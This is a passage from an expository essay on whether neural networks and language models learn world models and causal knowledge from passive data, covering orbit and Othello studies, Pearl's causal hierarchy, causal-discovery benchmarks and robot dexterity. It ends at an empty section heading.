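Vafa and colleagues found a similar pattern in Othello. A network trained on random games produced almost perfect games after forced detours, while one trained on championship games failed immediately. The championship network had far fewer games to learn from, and champions also avoid many positions that random play reaches. All of these networks, including the ones that recovered, learned from recordings and had no body.

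Language models in public use had the same weakness in a simple seating puzzle. GPT-4 solved every puzzle when the clues fixed where all three people sat. But when two sets of clues left the same arrangements open, it often accepted different further clues for each, and it scored only 0.21 on the same-place test. Models from 2024 are a poor guide to current ones, but the result shows that solving complete puzzles did not establish that GPT-4 had a consistent model of the seats.

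### Ellipses without forces

In the seventeenth century, Johannes Kepler described the planets' orbits as ellipses, a description that predicts where a planet will be. Isaac Newton later explained the orbits by a force, and his explanation also applies to cannonballs and tides. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) tested which kind of knowledge a network acquires when it learns to predict orbits.

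They trained a network with 109 million parameters on 10 million simulated solar systems. Its predictions had an R² above 0.9999, and its average squared error one step ahead was about 6,000 times smaller than if it had assumed that planets stay still. The researchers then trained it a little further to predict the gravitational force on a planet, which follows Newton's law:

F = G · m₁m₂ / r²

Here m₁ and m₂ are the masses of the planet and the sun, r is the distance between them, and G is a constant. A network that had already worked out the law should need few examples to learn this task, but this network's estimates were poor. The researchers used a program that searches for formulas to describe the estimates, and got a different formula for each of five samples of solar systems. In one formula, the force depended on the cosine of the cosine of a mass and not on distance. A simple method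 given the true positions, speeds and masses led to the right law every time.

They also gave three leading language models of 2025 the positions of a planet and ten values of the force, without saying what the values represented. When asked to estimate the missing values, the models mostly did poorly. All three could presumably have stated Newton's law, but they did not apply it to these numbers.

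In *From Kepler to Newton*, Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026) traced the failure partly to how the original researchers had prepared the data. They had divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins and given every bin its own arbitrary token, so the tokens did not indicate that bin 3,000 is next to bin 3,001. Probes showed that the network had only partly learned which bins were close together. A circular orbit came out as a fuzzy cloud, and a network needs to measure distances to calculate a force that depends on them.

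Liu and colleagues gave their network ordinary numbers instead, and varied how many past positions it could use. Newton's law needs only two. For a short time step Δt, a planet's next position is approximately

r(t+Δt) ≈ 2r(t) − r(t−Δt) − GM · r(t)/|r(t)|³ · Δt²

where r is the planet's position relative to the sun and M is the sun's mass. The first two terms continue the planet's motion in a straight line, and the last one adds the sun's pull. When the network could use only two positions, a linear probe recovered the force almost perfectly, with an R² of about 0.999. When it could use 100, the probe recovered the force less well, at about 0.9, but recovered the dimensions of the ellipse at about 0.998.

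The network with the longer history also made better predictions, because fitting an ellipse to many points averages out small errors, while a calculation from two points magnifies them. This is a problem for the argument that better prediction brings a network closer to the process behind the data, since the network that predicted best had learned the shape of the orbits and not their cause. The other network had help in learning the force, because people who knew Newton's law had chosen the number of positions.

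The ellipse is still a true description, and a network that has found it has a partial world model. That network would fail if the sun suddenly lost half its mass, because the planet would leave its old ellipse. A network that calculated forces might still predict the planet's path if it could take the new mass into account. Liu and colleagues suspect that such networks would do better in unfamiliar conditions, but they didn't test this. They also read the force from the activations without changing it, so the evidence that the network used the force is weaker than the evidence from Othello.

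### Ratings of what people sense and do

Ratings of words can show which parts of a concept a model fails to pick up from text. *Large language models without grounding recover non-sensorimotor but not sensorimotor features* (Xu, Peng and colleagues, 2025, *Nature Human Behaviour*) compared people's ratings of about 4,442 words with those of GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and two Google models. The human ratings came from two large existing collections, and the models answered the same questions. Some questions had no direct connection with the senses, such as how exciting a word is. Others were sensory, such as how much one experiences a flower by smelling it, or motor, such as how much one experiences it through actions of the torso.

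People also disagree with each other, so the researchers checked whether a model resembled individual people less than they resembled one another. They found no evidence that it did in 16 of 28 comparisons on questions without a direct sensory link, 4 of 24 on sensory questions and 2 of 20 on motor questions. GPT-4 did best, matching people on all seven non-sensory questions, four of the six sensory ones and two of the five motor ones.

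Models trained on both images and text were closer to people than text-only models were on questions related to vision. The two groups also differed in other ways, so images may not fully explain the gap. But the order of the results is what one would expect if text leaves out more about movement than about feelings.

Newer models have narrowed the gap in ratings. *The Grounding Gap* (Chlapanis, Menis Mastromichalakis and Papadimitriou, 2026) tested 21 models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6. When models rated nouns on features such as colour and taste, the best model's agreement with people was only about 0.1 below the agreement between groups of people, on a scale where 1 is perfect. *Contextualized sensorimotor norms* also describes work in which some further training on human ratings substantially improved a model's answers about the senses.

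The difference was much larger when nobody specified the features. People often mention feelings when asked what comes to mind for an abstract word such as "art", but the models mostly gave associated words. Across several hundred abstract words, no model's answers correlated with people's above 0.38, while the correlation between groups of people was about 0.97. Larger models did no better. In two of Google's open models, Chlapanis and colleagues found internal features linked to the senses and to social life. Strengthening these features made the models mention sensory and social aspects more often. The models evidently had the information, but used it less than people do unless a question required it.

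All of these studies measure how closely models resemble people, not how accurately they model the world. A system could rate the smell of flowers exactly as people do and be unable to predict how long cut flowers will last, while a botanist with no sense of smell might be able to predict how long they will last but not rate their smell.

### Physics in video

Hassabis told Fridman that Veo 3 had learned some physics by watching, and mentioned clips of clear liquids in hydraulic presses. He inferred that the model must be extracting "some underlying structure around how these materials behave". The taxi and orbit studies suggest that it may instead have learned shortcuts that work for the kinds of scene it has seen.

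To distinguish these explanations, Kang, Yue and colleagues built a flat simulated world in *How Far Is Video Generation from World Model* (2024). Simple shapes moved at constant speed, collided or fell, always obeying the laws of mechanics, and the researchers trained video generators to continue clips from the first few frames. For speeds and sizes within the training range, larger networks and more clips made the errors very small. The generators also got better at new combinations of familiar objects when they were trained on a wider variety of combinations. They failed on speeds and sizes outside the training range, even with larger networks and more clips.

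When the training clips showed slow and fast balls but none in between, a video generator tended to speed up or slow down a medium-speed ball to match those clips. It had apparently matched the most similar examples instead of learning that a ball keeps its speed. It also matched examples by colour before shape, so an object whose colour and shape had not appeared together in training could change shape mid-clip. A child who has played with balls does not expect this, although the experiment doesn't show whether children learn it by playing.

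Real scenes are harder to score, because no formula gives the right answer for each pixel. For the Physics-IQ test, Motamed, Culp and colleagues filmed 66 situations, such as one object striking another or a liquid spreading, twice each from three angles (*Do Generative Video Models Understand Physical Principles?*, 2025). Because two takes of the same event differ slightly, they set a score of 100% to mean that a generated clip matched the real footage as closely as the two takes matched each other. The best generator scored 29.5%. Realistic images did not indicate correct physics, since OpenAI's Sora made some of the most realistic clips but scored only about 10%.

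IntPhys 2, which Bordes, Garrido and colleagues introduced in 2025, uses a method from research on infants. It pairs a clip of a possible event with a similar clip of an impossible one, such as an object vanishing behind a screen or passing through a wall. Most models did no better than chance at identifying the impossible clip, while people were almost always right.

Video generators have changed quickly since these tests appeared, so the scores are a poor guide to what the best ones can do at the end of 2026.

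### Forecasting hurricanes

Weather gives a clearer case, because forecasts can be checked against what happens. Neural networks now forecast the atmosphere extremely well, even though it is chaotic, meaning that tiny differences at the start lead to very different outcomes. Hassabis suggested to Fridman that chaotic systems might be hard for neural networks to model. AFP reported in *AI sharpens hurricane forecasts, but humans still call the shots* (November 2026) that Google DeepMind's network makes three-day hurricane forecasts as good, on average, as earlier models' two-day forecasts. The US National Hurricane Center ranks it among its best tools.

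In the 2026 season up to 6 September, the network predicted storm paths better than the center's official forecasts, by as much as 30% at five days, according to Michael Lowry's *The AI Model that Continues to Blow Away the Competition*. It predicted storm strength roughly as well as the official forecasts did. The network has no body and has never acted on the weather. It does rely on instruments, much as Brooks's robots relied on sonar, because forecasters have to start it with recent measurements of the atmosphere.

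The success of a network that learned to forecast the weather from records is strong evidence against the view that a system must act in the physical world before it can predict it. But that success doesn't show whether the network would predict correctly if someone altered the weather. Suppose engineers proposed to weaken a hurricane by cooling the sea in its path. The records include many storms that crossed cool water, but the water was cool because of the season, the latitude or an earlier storm, which also affect the winds and humidity. A network could forecast well from these conditions together and still be wrong about the effect of cooling the water alone.

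It might also be right, if it has learned something close to the physics of storms. We can't tell from its record, because all of those forecasts were for an atmosphere that nobody had altered in this way. The two orbit networks posed the same problem, since both predicted familiar orbits well but only one represented the force precisely.

### When a partial model is good enough

Brooks was wrong if he meant that a network trained to predict recordings has no model of the world. His practical worry about reliability depends on what a partial model leaves out and whether anyone will need the missing part.

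Vafa and colleagues, who ran the 2025 orbit study, also took a network trained to predict Othello moves and trained it further to output the whole board. It often got some squares wrong, but the legal moves on its mistaken board were frequently the same as those on the real one. They concluded that the network had kept enough information about the board to find legal moves. That is enough for predicting moves, but not for every other use of the board. The incomplete model still helped with a different task. A network trained to identify the player with more discs was right 96% of the time if it had first learned to predict moves, compared with 75% if it had not.

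A system with a high success rate at each step can still fail at long tasks. If it gets each step right with probability p, and one error ruins the whole task, its chance of completing n steps is pⁿ. With p at 99.9%, it would complete 40 steps about 96% of the time but 1,000 steps only 37% of the time. This formula doesn't apply to a system that can recover from its errors, so recovery often matters more than a small gain in accuracy.

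Training on perfect recordings prepares a model poorly to recover from its own errors. When Liu and colleagues first trained a network on exact planetary positions, its small errors accumulated until it predicted planets falling into the sun or leaving the solar system. They fixed this by adding random errors to the positions it saw in training, while still requiring the correct next position. A moderate amount of noise gave the best predictions, and too much obscured the orbit. As with the taxi network that learned from random wandering, the solution was to train on a wider range of situations, including ones in which something had already gone wrong.

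A designer can therefore test a world model by bringing it to the same situation in different ways, forcing it off the usual path, and changing a condition that was constant in its training data. This was fairly easy for Manhattan because the researchers had a complete map to check against. Nobody has an equally complete reference for most of what language models write about, and developers can test only some of the situations that users will bring.

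## Can a system learn causes without acting?

We can't tell from the hurricane network's record whether it could predict the effect of cooling the sea. The same question applies more widely to language models, because people who ask them for advice usually want to know what would change if they followed it.

### Seeing, doing and imagining

Pearl sorts questions about the world into three levels, which *Generalizing Causal Decision-Making* (2026) labels seeing, doing and imagining. Questions about seeing include what a doctor can infer about a disease from a symptom. Questions about doing include whether taking aspirin will cure a headache. Questions about imagining, usually called counterfactuals, include whether someone's headache would still have gone away without the aspirin they took.

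Pearl's notation distinguishes observation from intervention. P(y | x) is the probability of y in cases where x happens to be true, while P(y | do(x)) is the probability of y if someone makes x true. Pearl's *Theoretical Impediments to Machine Learning With Seven Sparks from the Causal Revolution* (2018) gives the example of asking what will happen if we double a price. We can't answer this just by looking at sales from times when the price was high, because whatever raised the price then, such as a shortage, may also have affected sales.

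Slipping can be more common where there is a warning sign, even though putting up a sign makes it less likely. Suppose the floors in a building are wet 20% of the time, and a warning sign stands on 90% of wet floors and 10% of dry ones. The chance of slipping is 10% on a wet floor without a sign, 5% on a wet floor with one, and 1% on a dry floor. Out of 10,000 visits, 2,000 would be to wet floors and 8,000 to dry ones.

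| | Visits to wet floors | Visits to dry floors | Slips | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A sign happens to be there | 1,800 | 800 | 90 + 8 = 98 | 3.8% |
| No sign happens to be there | 200 | 7,200 | 20 + 72 = 92 | 1.2% |
| Someone has put signs everywhere | 2,000 | 8,000 | 100 + 80 = 180 | 1.8% |
| Someone has removed every sign | 2,000 | 8,000 | 200 + 80 = 280 | 2.8% |

People slip three times as often where they see a sign, yet signs prevent slips. The top two rows compare different floors, since 69% of the floors with signs are wet, compared with 3% of those without. The bottom two rows compare the same floors with and without signs. In symbols, with w standing for wet or dry:

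P(slip | sign) = Σ_w P(slip | sign, w) · P(w | sign)

P(slip | do(sign)) = Σ_w P(slip | sign, w) · P(w)

The only difference is the last term. Seeing a wet-floor sign is evidence that the floor is wet, but putting one down doesn't make the floor wet.

Imagining what would have happened otherwise requires still more. Suppose warning signs cut the share of visitors who slip on a wet floor from 10% to 5%, and a visitor slips where there is no sign. If signs never make anyone slip, they save half of the people who would otherwise fall. But signs might save all of those people and distract a different 5%, who fall instead. The probability that a sign would have saved this visitor could therefore be anywhere from 50% to 100%, and comparing groups of visitors with and without signs will not narrow that range. As Pearl points out about drug trials, nobody can re-run the experiment on the people who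 took the drug to see how they would have done without it.

### What observation leaves open

The calculation for putting signs everywhere assumed that people put out signs because floors are wet, which the counts don't show. Suppose instead that the signs have leaky bases filled with water and cause most of the puddles. The counts could be the same, but removing every sign would dry most of the floors and cut the rate to 1.2%, while putting signs everywhere would raise it to 3.8%. Both causal models fit everything an observer could count, so counting another million visits would not show whether signs help or harm.

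Elias Bareinboim and colleagues proved the causal hierarchy theorem in 2022. *Certifying Interventional Agreement Among Observationally Equivalent Causal Models* (2026) summarises the theorem as showing that, for almost all causal models, data from a lower level of the hierarchy do not determine the answers at the levels above. A model picked at random has probability zero of being an exception.

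The theorem allows some causal conclusions from observation, since anyone who knows that the water comes before the sign can do the calculation in the table. It also doesn't cover data that already include interventions, and text is full of these. People write up drug trials, describe cakes that failed when they left out the baking powder, and explain which change to a program fixed a fault. A sentence such as "accidents rose after we took the signs away" describes the effect of an intervention, and a language model can learn from it without intervening itself.

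Lampinen, Chan and colleagues (2023) dispute Pearl's argument that a system which only optimises some property of observed data remains at the level of seeing. In *Passive learning of active causal strategies in agents and language models*, they reply that the experimental data in a scientific paper do not become observational because someone reads the paper instead of writing it.

This reply shows that the theorem does not prove that language models cannot know causes, but it does not show how much they do know. People write up only some experiments, and they also record mistaken beliefs about causes. If a report states only that signs reduce slips in one building, a reader with a good causal model could often work out what signs would do in another building where visitors ignore them, but a reader who had merely collected reported results could not.

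### Learning to experiment from a record

Lampinen and colleagues also tested whether a network can learn how to find causes from a fixed record. They trained it only to imitate an expert. In each episode, the expert worked out the causal links among five variables, A to E, by setting each one in turn and seeing what changed. It then used those links to make one chosen variable as large as possible. The links differed between episodes, but in the training data D never influenced E, even indirectly.

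The researchers then let the network act on new systems in which D was the main influence on E. It carried out the experiments, found this link, which had never appeared in its training data, and earned nearly the maximum reward. Its choices agreed with the best strategy significantly more than with any of four simpler rules, two of which relied on correlations. In a harder version with ten variables, a cue marked the five that mattered, and the network learned to experiment on only those five, even in combinations that were absent from its training.

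A similar test used Chinchilla, a language model with 70 billion parameters and no training beyond next-token prediction. The model had to find out whether colour, shape or texture determined which object earned a reward, by changing one object and then seeing whether choosing it earned the reward. Its prompt contained four worked examples, which covered only two of the three features. It could extend the method to the third feature only if the examples included explanations or reasoning.

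The network did not have to act to learn how to experiment, but it did have to act to find out how each new system worked. Follow-up tests showed that watching the new system was not enough. In this case, Ma and Narayanan's claim that an agent needs interaction to understand causes therefore holds for discovering a new causal link, but not for learning how to look for one.

The training data were also unusually helpful because they showed an expert who experimented thoroughly and made no mistakes. The systems were small and had no feedback loops, which are common in economies and living bodies. Lampinen and colleagues do not claim passive learning is as good as active learning. They expect models that also train on the results of their own actions to be more robust, and developers now train leading models this way.

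### What robustness requires

Richens and Everitt (2024), in *Robust agents learn causal world models*, proved that there is a limit to how well a system can cope with changed conditions by using shortcuts instead of learning causes. They consider an agent that makes a single decision, such as a diagnosis, from whatever it can observe. Someone intervenes on the environment and tells the agent what has changed, and the agent must decide without retraining. If it makes the best decision after every such intervention, and after every random mixture of interventions, its decisions almost always contain enough information to reconstruct the causal model of everything that affects the outcome.

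Their proof works by finding the points at which the agent changes its mind. Suppose an agent can pay £50 for a policy that pays out £100 if the next visitor slips, so it should buy whenever the chance of a slip is above 50%. Someone tells the agent that, with probability q, they will put a sign on the floor, and that otherwise they will trip the visitor. If p is the chance of slipping when someone has put a sign there, the total chance of a fall is

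q · p + (1 − q)

The agent should buy when q is small but not when q is close to 1, switching where the total equals one half, at q = 0.5 / (1 − p). An observer who sees the agent switch at 0.509 can calculate that p is 1.8%, the correct figure for doing. An agent that had confused seeing with doing would use 3.8% and switch at 0.520. Repeating this for other interventions reveals which variables affect which, and how strongly, including variables that the agent cannot observe.

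Richens and Everitt also proved the converse, that an agent with an accurate causal model has enough information to make good decisions after such changes. In their example, a doctor moves to a ward where every patient has received a new treatment. The doctor can't experiment with random decisions, so to decide well after any such move, they must know how the treatment affects diseases and how the diseases produce symptoms.

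The assumptions are demanding, however. The agent must handle interventions on every relevant variable, and no real system has shown that it can. If the agent performs slightly worse than the best possible one, the reconstruction is only approximate and may miss weak causal links. In the insurance example, the agent that confuses seeing with doing never loses more than about £1 on a £50 bet compared with the best decision. Anyone who accepts losses of that size cannot use its performance to rule out the confusion.

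The theorem also covers only decisions that don't change the environment, such as classifying an image, so it excludes most of what robots and software agents do. Richens and Everitt expected that this restriction could be removed, and according to its title, a later paper cited in *Planning under Distribution Shifts with Causal POMDPs* (2026) shows that the result holds without it.

Richens and Everitt's theorem concerns what a robust agent must know, not how the agent could have learned it. They note that an agent cannot learn a causal model that its training data leave undetermined. Combined with the causal hierarchy theorem, this gives the critics a good argument against systems trained only on passive observation, such as a network given only street-camera footage. Without other knowledge, such a system cannot be robust to every intervention. The argument is weaker against language models,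 because their data contain reports of interventions. It also does not show that an agent needs a body, since neither theorem depends on how the agent obtained its causal knowledge.

### What pursuing many goals requires

A second theorem covers agents whose actions do change their surroundings. In *General agents contain world models*, Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) consider an agent that can pursue many goals in one environment, including goals that are long sequences of steps. They assume that the environment has finitely many states, the agent can observe all of them and get from any one to any other, and the rules never change. If the agent succeeds nearly as often as the best possible agent, an observer can work out from its choices what each action is likely to do.

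The observer offers the agent either-or goals. Suppose a robot has a key that opens a stiff lock on 30% of tries. The observer asks it to try the key 100 times, to achieve either at most r openings or more than r, and to show its choice by its first action. A competent robot aims for more than 20 openings when r is 20 and at most 40 when r is 40. It switches when r is close to 30, which reveals the probability that the key opens the lock.

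The error in the observer's estimate P̂ of a true probability P is at most

√( 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) )

where n is the number of steps in the longest goals the agent can handle and δ is its worst failure rate compared with the best possible agent. For example, let n be 50 and δ be 10%. If an action has a given result half the time, the estimate is within 0.11 of the truth. If the result occurs only 1% of the time, the estimate is within 0.02, which sounds better but is twice the probability itself. The agent might not know that this result is possible at all. Rare results matter a great deal for reliability, and competence at ordinary goals guarantees little knowledge of them.

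The theorem doesn't cover agents that optimise only the immediate result of their next action. Richens and colleagues proved that such an agent can behave perfectly without its choices revealing any of these probabilities. They present the theorem as an answer to Brooks's slogan that the world is its own best model, but it doesn't apply to his robots Allen and Herbert, which had a few built-in behaviours and could not take on arbitrary sequences of goals.

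*General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) extends the result to agents that act partly at random or cannot see everything, and shows that simpler goals are enough for the proof. *World Models in Pieces* (2026) considers agents that are good at some goals and poor at others, as most real systems are. An observer can construct a false model of the environment that fits such an agent's behaviour just as well as the true one, so only parts of the agent's world model can be certified. In their own experiment with 20 states and 5 actions, Richens and colleagues still recovered a fairly accurate model from agents that failed completely at some goals. These agents had learned from records of random actions.

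Richens and colleagues conclude that adapting to new environments requires strictly more causal knowledge than adapting to new goals. A robot that delivers parcels in the building with the wet floors could learn that visitors slip more often near signs, and plan its routes perfectly, without knowing whether the water causes the signs or the signs cause the water. It would need to know this only if the staff changed how they used the signs. Similarly, an assistant that handles every kind of request well may still fail when the conditions behind those requests change.

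### Causal parrots and the early tests

The theorems apply to agents that meet a standard of performance, and researchers still have to find out whether language models do. Matej Zečević, Moritz Willig and colleagues argued in 2023 that the models are "causal parrots" that talk about causes without reasoning about them. Willig and others had written in an earlier paper, quoted by Lampinen and colleagues, that the models "simply recite the causal knowledge embedded in the data" and that nobody should expect them to generalise.

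Researchers therefore built tests that a model could not pass by reciting facts. Corr2Cause, from 2023, gives a model a list of which variables are correlated, and the model must judge whether a particular causal claim follows. CLadder, from the same year, provides a short story that includes the causal links and some probabilities, and the model must answer a question at one of Pearl's three levels. Both tests supply the question and all the evidence, so they test reasoning about causes but not finding them.

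*Why LLMs Fail at Causal Discovery and How Interventional Agents Escape* (2026) extended Corr2Cause to problems with up to 24 variables. It left the language model unchanged and used a separate program to track the possible causal graphs. The program prompted the model with simple questions, such as whether one variable would change if someone set another, and used the answers to eliminate graphs. On average, this approach beat two methods of further training the model by 24%, with larger gains on larger problems. The improvement came from better tracking of the graphs and better questions, without giving the model a body or more data.

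### When models choose their own experiments

In newer tests, a hidden causal model generates the data, and the language model decides what to measure and what to change. *CausaLab* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) puts the language model in a simulated laboratory with two crystals that obey the same invented laws. It can read earlier measurements and change the properties of one crystal, and must then predict the resonance frequency of the other. Because the laws are new in every episode, the model can't have learned them from its training data.

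Yang and colleagues also scored how well the model recovered the causal links, on a scale where 1 is perfect. With six variables and no experiments, GPT-5.2 predicted the frequency correctly in 92% of episodes but scored only 0.47 on the links. With a mixture of observation and experiments, its prediction accuracy fell to 80%, but its link score rose to 0.80. This largely fits Pearl's levels, since observation was enough for prediction and experiments helped to reveal the causes. The gap between prediction and link scores is weaker evidence of a lack of understanding than it may seem, because the model could see all the other properties of the second crystal. It could predict frequency from one equation without knowing how the other properties affected each other.

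Many failures in this test had little to do with access to the world. Models typically left about half of their experiments unused and submitted explanations that contradicted their own data. On problems with four variables, one instruction to check the explanation against the data raised accuracy from 48% to 60%.

*Active Causal Discovery Benchmark* (Deb, Shah and Krishnan, 2026) reports worse results for GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. The models had to draw the causal graph of a system with four to seven variables after a limited number of interventions. A standard statistical algorithm with a simple rule for choosing interventions scored 42.7%, Claude 31.7% and GPT-5.4 22.9%, while random graphs scored 23.6%. Claude scored higher, at 36.1%, when it could only observe, so it was not making good use of its interventions. But the models had to judge tables of at most 50 observations without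 running any code. Each level of difficulty also had only eight problems, and Deb and colleagues describe the results as a check on their benchmark.

The best evidence about current models comes from *ACED* (Chen, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026). Each problem is a simulated production system, such as a greenhouse or a data centre, whose output has fallen. The model has 15 experiments to find the cause and recommend a fix. In each, it can either measure 400 units as they run, or set any combination of about 25 controls and see what happens to 400 new units. It can also write code to analyse the results. The names and quantities are realistic, but the effect of each control is assigned at random, so knowing about real greenhouses helps little.

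A fix passes if it achieves at least 90% of the improvement that the best fix would, and the model must also give a mostly correct account of the causes. GPT-6 Astra met both standards in 43% of problems, GPT-6.1 Sol in 32% and Claude Opus 5.5 in 17%. Gemini 3.1 Pro and all the open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, stayed below 4%. How often a model found a working fix depended heavily on the kind of problem:

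| What makes the problem hard | GPT-6 Astra | GPT-6.1 Sol | Claude Opus 5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only one setting reaches the hidden cause | 83% | 61% | 65% |
| One control improves the reported result but not the real one | 78% | 72% | 72% |
| The fix works only at a middling dose | 72% | 61% | 37% |
| Two controls work mainly in combination | 61% | 50% | 3% |
| The correlation points in the wrong direction | 56% | 39% | 38% |
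| Two separate causes each need a fix | 6% | 0% | 2% |
| A treatment helps one group and harms another | 6% | 0% | 0% |

Reciting causal knowledge cannot explain these successes, because no text describes what the controls do. GPT-6 Astra found a fix in more than half of the problems where the correlation was misleading. That refutes the strong form of the "causal parrots" objection, at least for the best models. But they are still not reliable investigators, because they would almost never find a working repair for a factory whose fault had two separate causes.

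Chen and colleagues traced where the investigations failed. Most open-weight models tested a useful control by itself in fewer than half the problems. The strongest models usually tested the right controls but often missed the dose or combination that worked. Models that tried a working fix almost always recommended it, so they were better at recognising good evidence than at deciding what evidence to collect.

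Their second set of tests supports this. When Chen and colleagues specified the causal question and let the models gather data, Claude Sonnet 5.5 answered all 50 basic questions correctly. Gemini 3.1 Pro got 96% of them right but almost never repaired a failing system. The repair problems are hard partly because of memory, since a model can see earlier results only through its own notes or by running code on the stored data. The study also compared the models with standard procedures rather than human engineers, who might also find 15 experiments too few.

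### The kittens on the carousel

The classic evidence that learning requires movement comes from a 1963 experiment on kittens by the psychologists Richard Held and Alan Hein. They raised the kittens in the dark except for sessions in pairs on a lit carousel. One kitten in each pair walked, and its movements carried the other around in a basket, so both saw much the same things. They then tested the kittens on a visual cliff, which has a shallow side and an apparent drop. The kittens that had walked could tell the two sides apart, but those that had only ridden showed no sign of it. Held and Hein concluded that self-produced movement is crucial for developing visual skills.

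A follow-up experiment strengthened this conclusion. Each kitten used one eye while it walked and the other while it rode. It later succeeded with the eye it had used for walking and failed with the other, so the riding kittens had not simply become timid or slow.

But other researchers had trouble replicating the original result. *Rediscovering Richard Held* (Bermejo, Hüg and Di Paolo, 2020) describes a study that tested whether the riding kittens had merely paid less attention. Some kittens in the study could not walk around but had toy cars to watch, and others could drive a small cart by lifting their heads. Both groups passed the cliff test, so walking was apparently unnecessary. Kittens that had as much light but nothing to hold their attention failed.

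Froese and Ortiz-Garin (2020) point out in *Where Is the Action in Perception?* that even this doesn't show that movement is unnecessary. All of the kittens could move their heads and eyes, and so could learn how their view changed when they did. Conversely, the riding kittens in the 1963 experiment may have seen the drop but lacked practice in using sight to guide their legs. A later experiment put pairs of mice on trackballs in virtual reality, where only one mouse in each pair controlled the scene. The other's visual system developed abnormally, but this may have been because the scene moved in ways unrelated to its own steps, not because it lacked control.

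To avoid that problem, Froese and Ortiz-Garin had 35 pairs of blindfolded people hold linked devices that vibrated according to their distance from an object. One person in each pair moved both devices, and the other person's hand moved with them. The researchers found no evidence that controlling the movement helped people judge which of two objects was wider, though several participants said they had used strategies that did not rely on spatial perception.

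The animal studies only weakly support the claim that a system must act to learn causes. They mostly tested whether an animal could guide its own body by sight. None tested whether it could work out how one thing in its surroundings affects another, which is the subject of Pearl's second level.

### Acting through software

Pearl's do(x) doesn't specify who sets x, or how. A program that shows a higher price to a random half of an online shop's visitors is intervening, and the random choice ensures that nothing else about the visitors explains the difference in sales. The program has no body, and neither did the models that repaired simulated greenhouses. A coding assistant does something similar when it changes one line of a program and reruns the tests.

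Having a body doesn't guarantee causal knowledge either. The cleaners in the wet-floor example act in the physical world all day, but they put signs where the floor is wet, which produces the misleading figures in the top half of the table. To learn from acting, they would sometimes have to leave out a sign they would normally put down. The action must not depend on the other causes of the result, or the learner must know how it does.

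Being software limits which variables a system can set. A language model can't heat a flask or mop a floor, but it can propose an experiment to a chemist or a cleaner and read the result. This works when people can describe the intervention and record the result. It is slow, and the model depends on people to carry out the experiment.

Choosing an action may be enough to learn about greenhouses and prices, but not to learn the effects of one's own movements. Held and his colleagues gave people prisms that shifted everything they saw to one side. People who walked around adapted to the shift. Those whom an experimenter pushed in a wheelchair did not, and neither did those who steered the wheelchair themselves. Held's team concluded that the feedback has to come from the particular behaviour that needs correcting. Some later studies found adaptation without any movement, but the team's result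 matters most for a robot hand, which has to learn what its own fingers will do.

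## Can more data give robots physical skill?

A robot has to learn what its own fingers will do, and several humanoid robot companies hope to teach this with recordings of people. Figure planned to train its robots on first-person video of people doing everyday tasks. Tesla had workers wear helmets and backpacks with five cameras while they folded T-shirts and picked things up. Brooks argued in September 2025 that robots trained this way won't become dexterous, however much investors spend on them.

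### Recordings made for human senses

Brooks starts from the claim that learning from data succeeded with speech, images and language because engineers had first prepared the data to suit human senses. For speech recognition, they separated sound into frequency bands, and they prepared images and language in equivalent ways.

A camera chip delivers an image as a stream of numbers, row by row. Software arranges the stream into a grid that keeps neighbouring points together, and aligns the red, green and blue values. A convolutional network then processes the grid. Kunihiko Fukushima modelled an early version of such networks on cells that David Hubel and Torsten Wiesel had studied in the visual cortex of cats and monkeys. A language model uses about 50,000 kinds of token for English. It turns each one into a list of numbers (12,288 in GPT-3), and tokens that appear in similar contexts get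 similar values. Brooks points out that writing itself carries language to people who are somewhere else.

Nobody has developed a technology that records what a hand feels, transmits it and lets another hand feel it. Companies therefore collect camera recordings of movement, which Brooks calls the wrong data.

Brooks also thinks that robot makers are teaching the wrong thing. Their networks learn a policy, a rule that turns current sensor readings into the robot's next action. But people handling small objects seem to follow a plan with several stages, using touch to adjust what they do at each stage. Brooks made this point tentatively in 2025, but in January 2026 he said he was confident that both points would hold for at least the next ten years.

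### The match and the numb fingertips

In a video from Roland Johansson's laboratory at Umeå University in Sweden, a woman takes a match from a box and lights it in seven seconds. In a second video, an anaesthetic has numbed her fingertips, though she can still feel the rest of her hand and the forces in her muscles. She repeatedly fails to pick up a match from the box, fails with one that has fallen on the table, and straightens the matches in the box before she gets hold of one. She then fumbles to turn it round, and the whole task takes about four times as long.

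Brooks cites a review of Johansson's early work, which counted about 17,000 light-touch receptors in the hairless skin of a hand, including about 1,000 at each fingertip. Some receptors respond to gentle pressure, and others to the tiny vibrations of an object that is starting to slip. Benjie Holson, who works with Brooks at Robust.AI, adds that the people who steer robots by remote control to produce training examples have no good way to feel the forces at the robot's wrists. They can do little more with the robot's fingers than open and close them, and Holson guesses that their precision is one to three centimetres, which is good enough for folding towels.

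The match test shows that touch matters a great deal to someone who learned to light matches with it. But the woman still lit the match without touch, even though she had no time to practise that way. A robot that never had touch might learn to rely on other signals, such as images from close-up cameras or the current its motors draw.

One reader told Brooks about a woman born without a sense of touch who lives independently and has a job. He replied that her dexterity is very different from what factory work or nursing requires, and that nobody without touch can reach into a bag and pick out the right object without seeing it. The bag example is better evidence than the match example, because a robot that relies on cameras can't learn to see through cloth by practising. A camera in the robot's palm would help only until the object covered it.

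### Learning from nearly raw pixels

Brooks's account of image labelling is partly out of date. In 2020, Google researchers introduced the vision transformer, which cuts an image into small squares and treats them much as a language model treats tokens. It doesn't use convolution, and it has to learn from the images which squares are next to each other. With enough training images, it matched or beat the best convolutional networks. Other researchers later got good results by treating every pixel as a separate token. Sutton's bitter lesson therefore seems to apply to image labelling, one of Brooks's own examples.

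This weakens the idea that engineers must build the structure of a sense into the network, but it doesn't answer Brooks's point about recording. A vision transformer still needs photographs to train on, and billions of them exist because people wanted to look at them. If a comparable record of what hands feel existed, a network might learn the structure of touch from it.

Brooks concedes that language models became fluent without the experience everyone had expected them to need, which raises another objection. A reader asked him whether enough video might similarly give robots manual skill. A language model learns from text and produces text, but a robot learning from video has to produce forces, which video does not record. Video shows only some of their effects, such as a sponge flattening or a bag tearing.

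### How a vision-language-action model works

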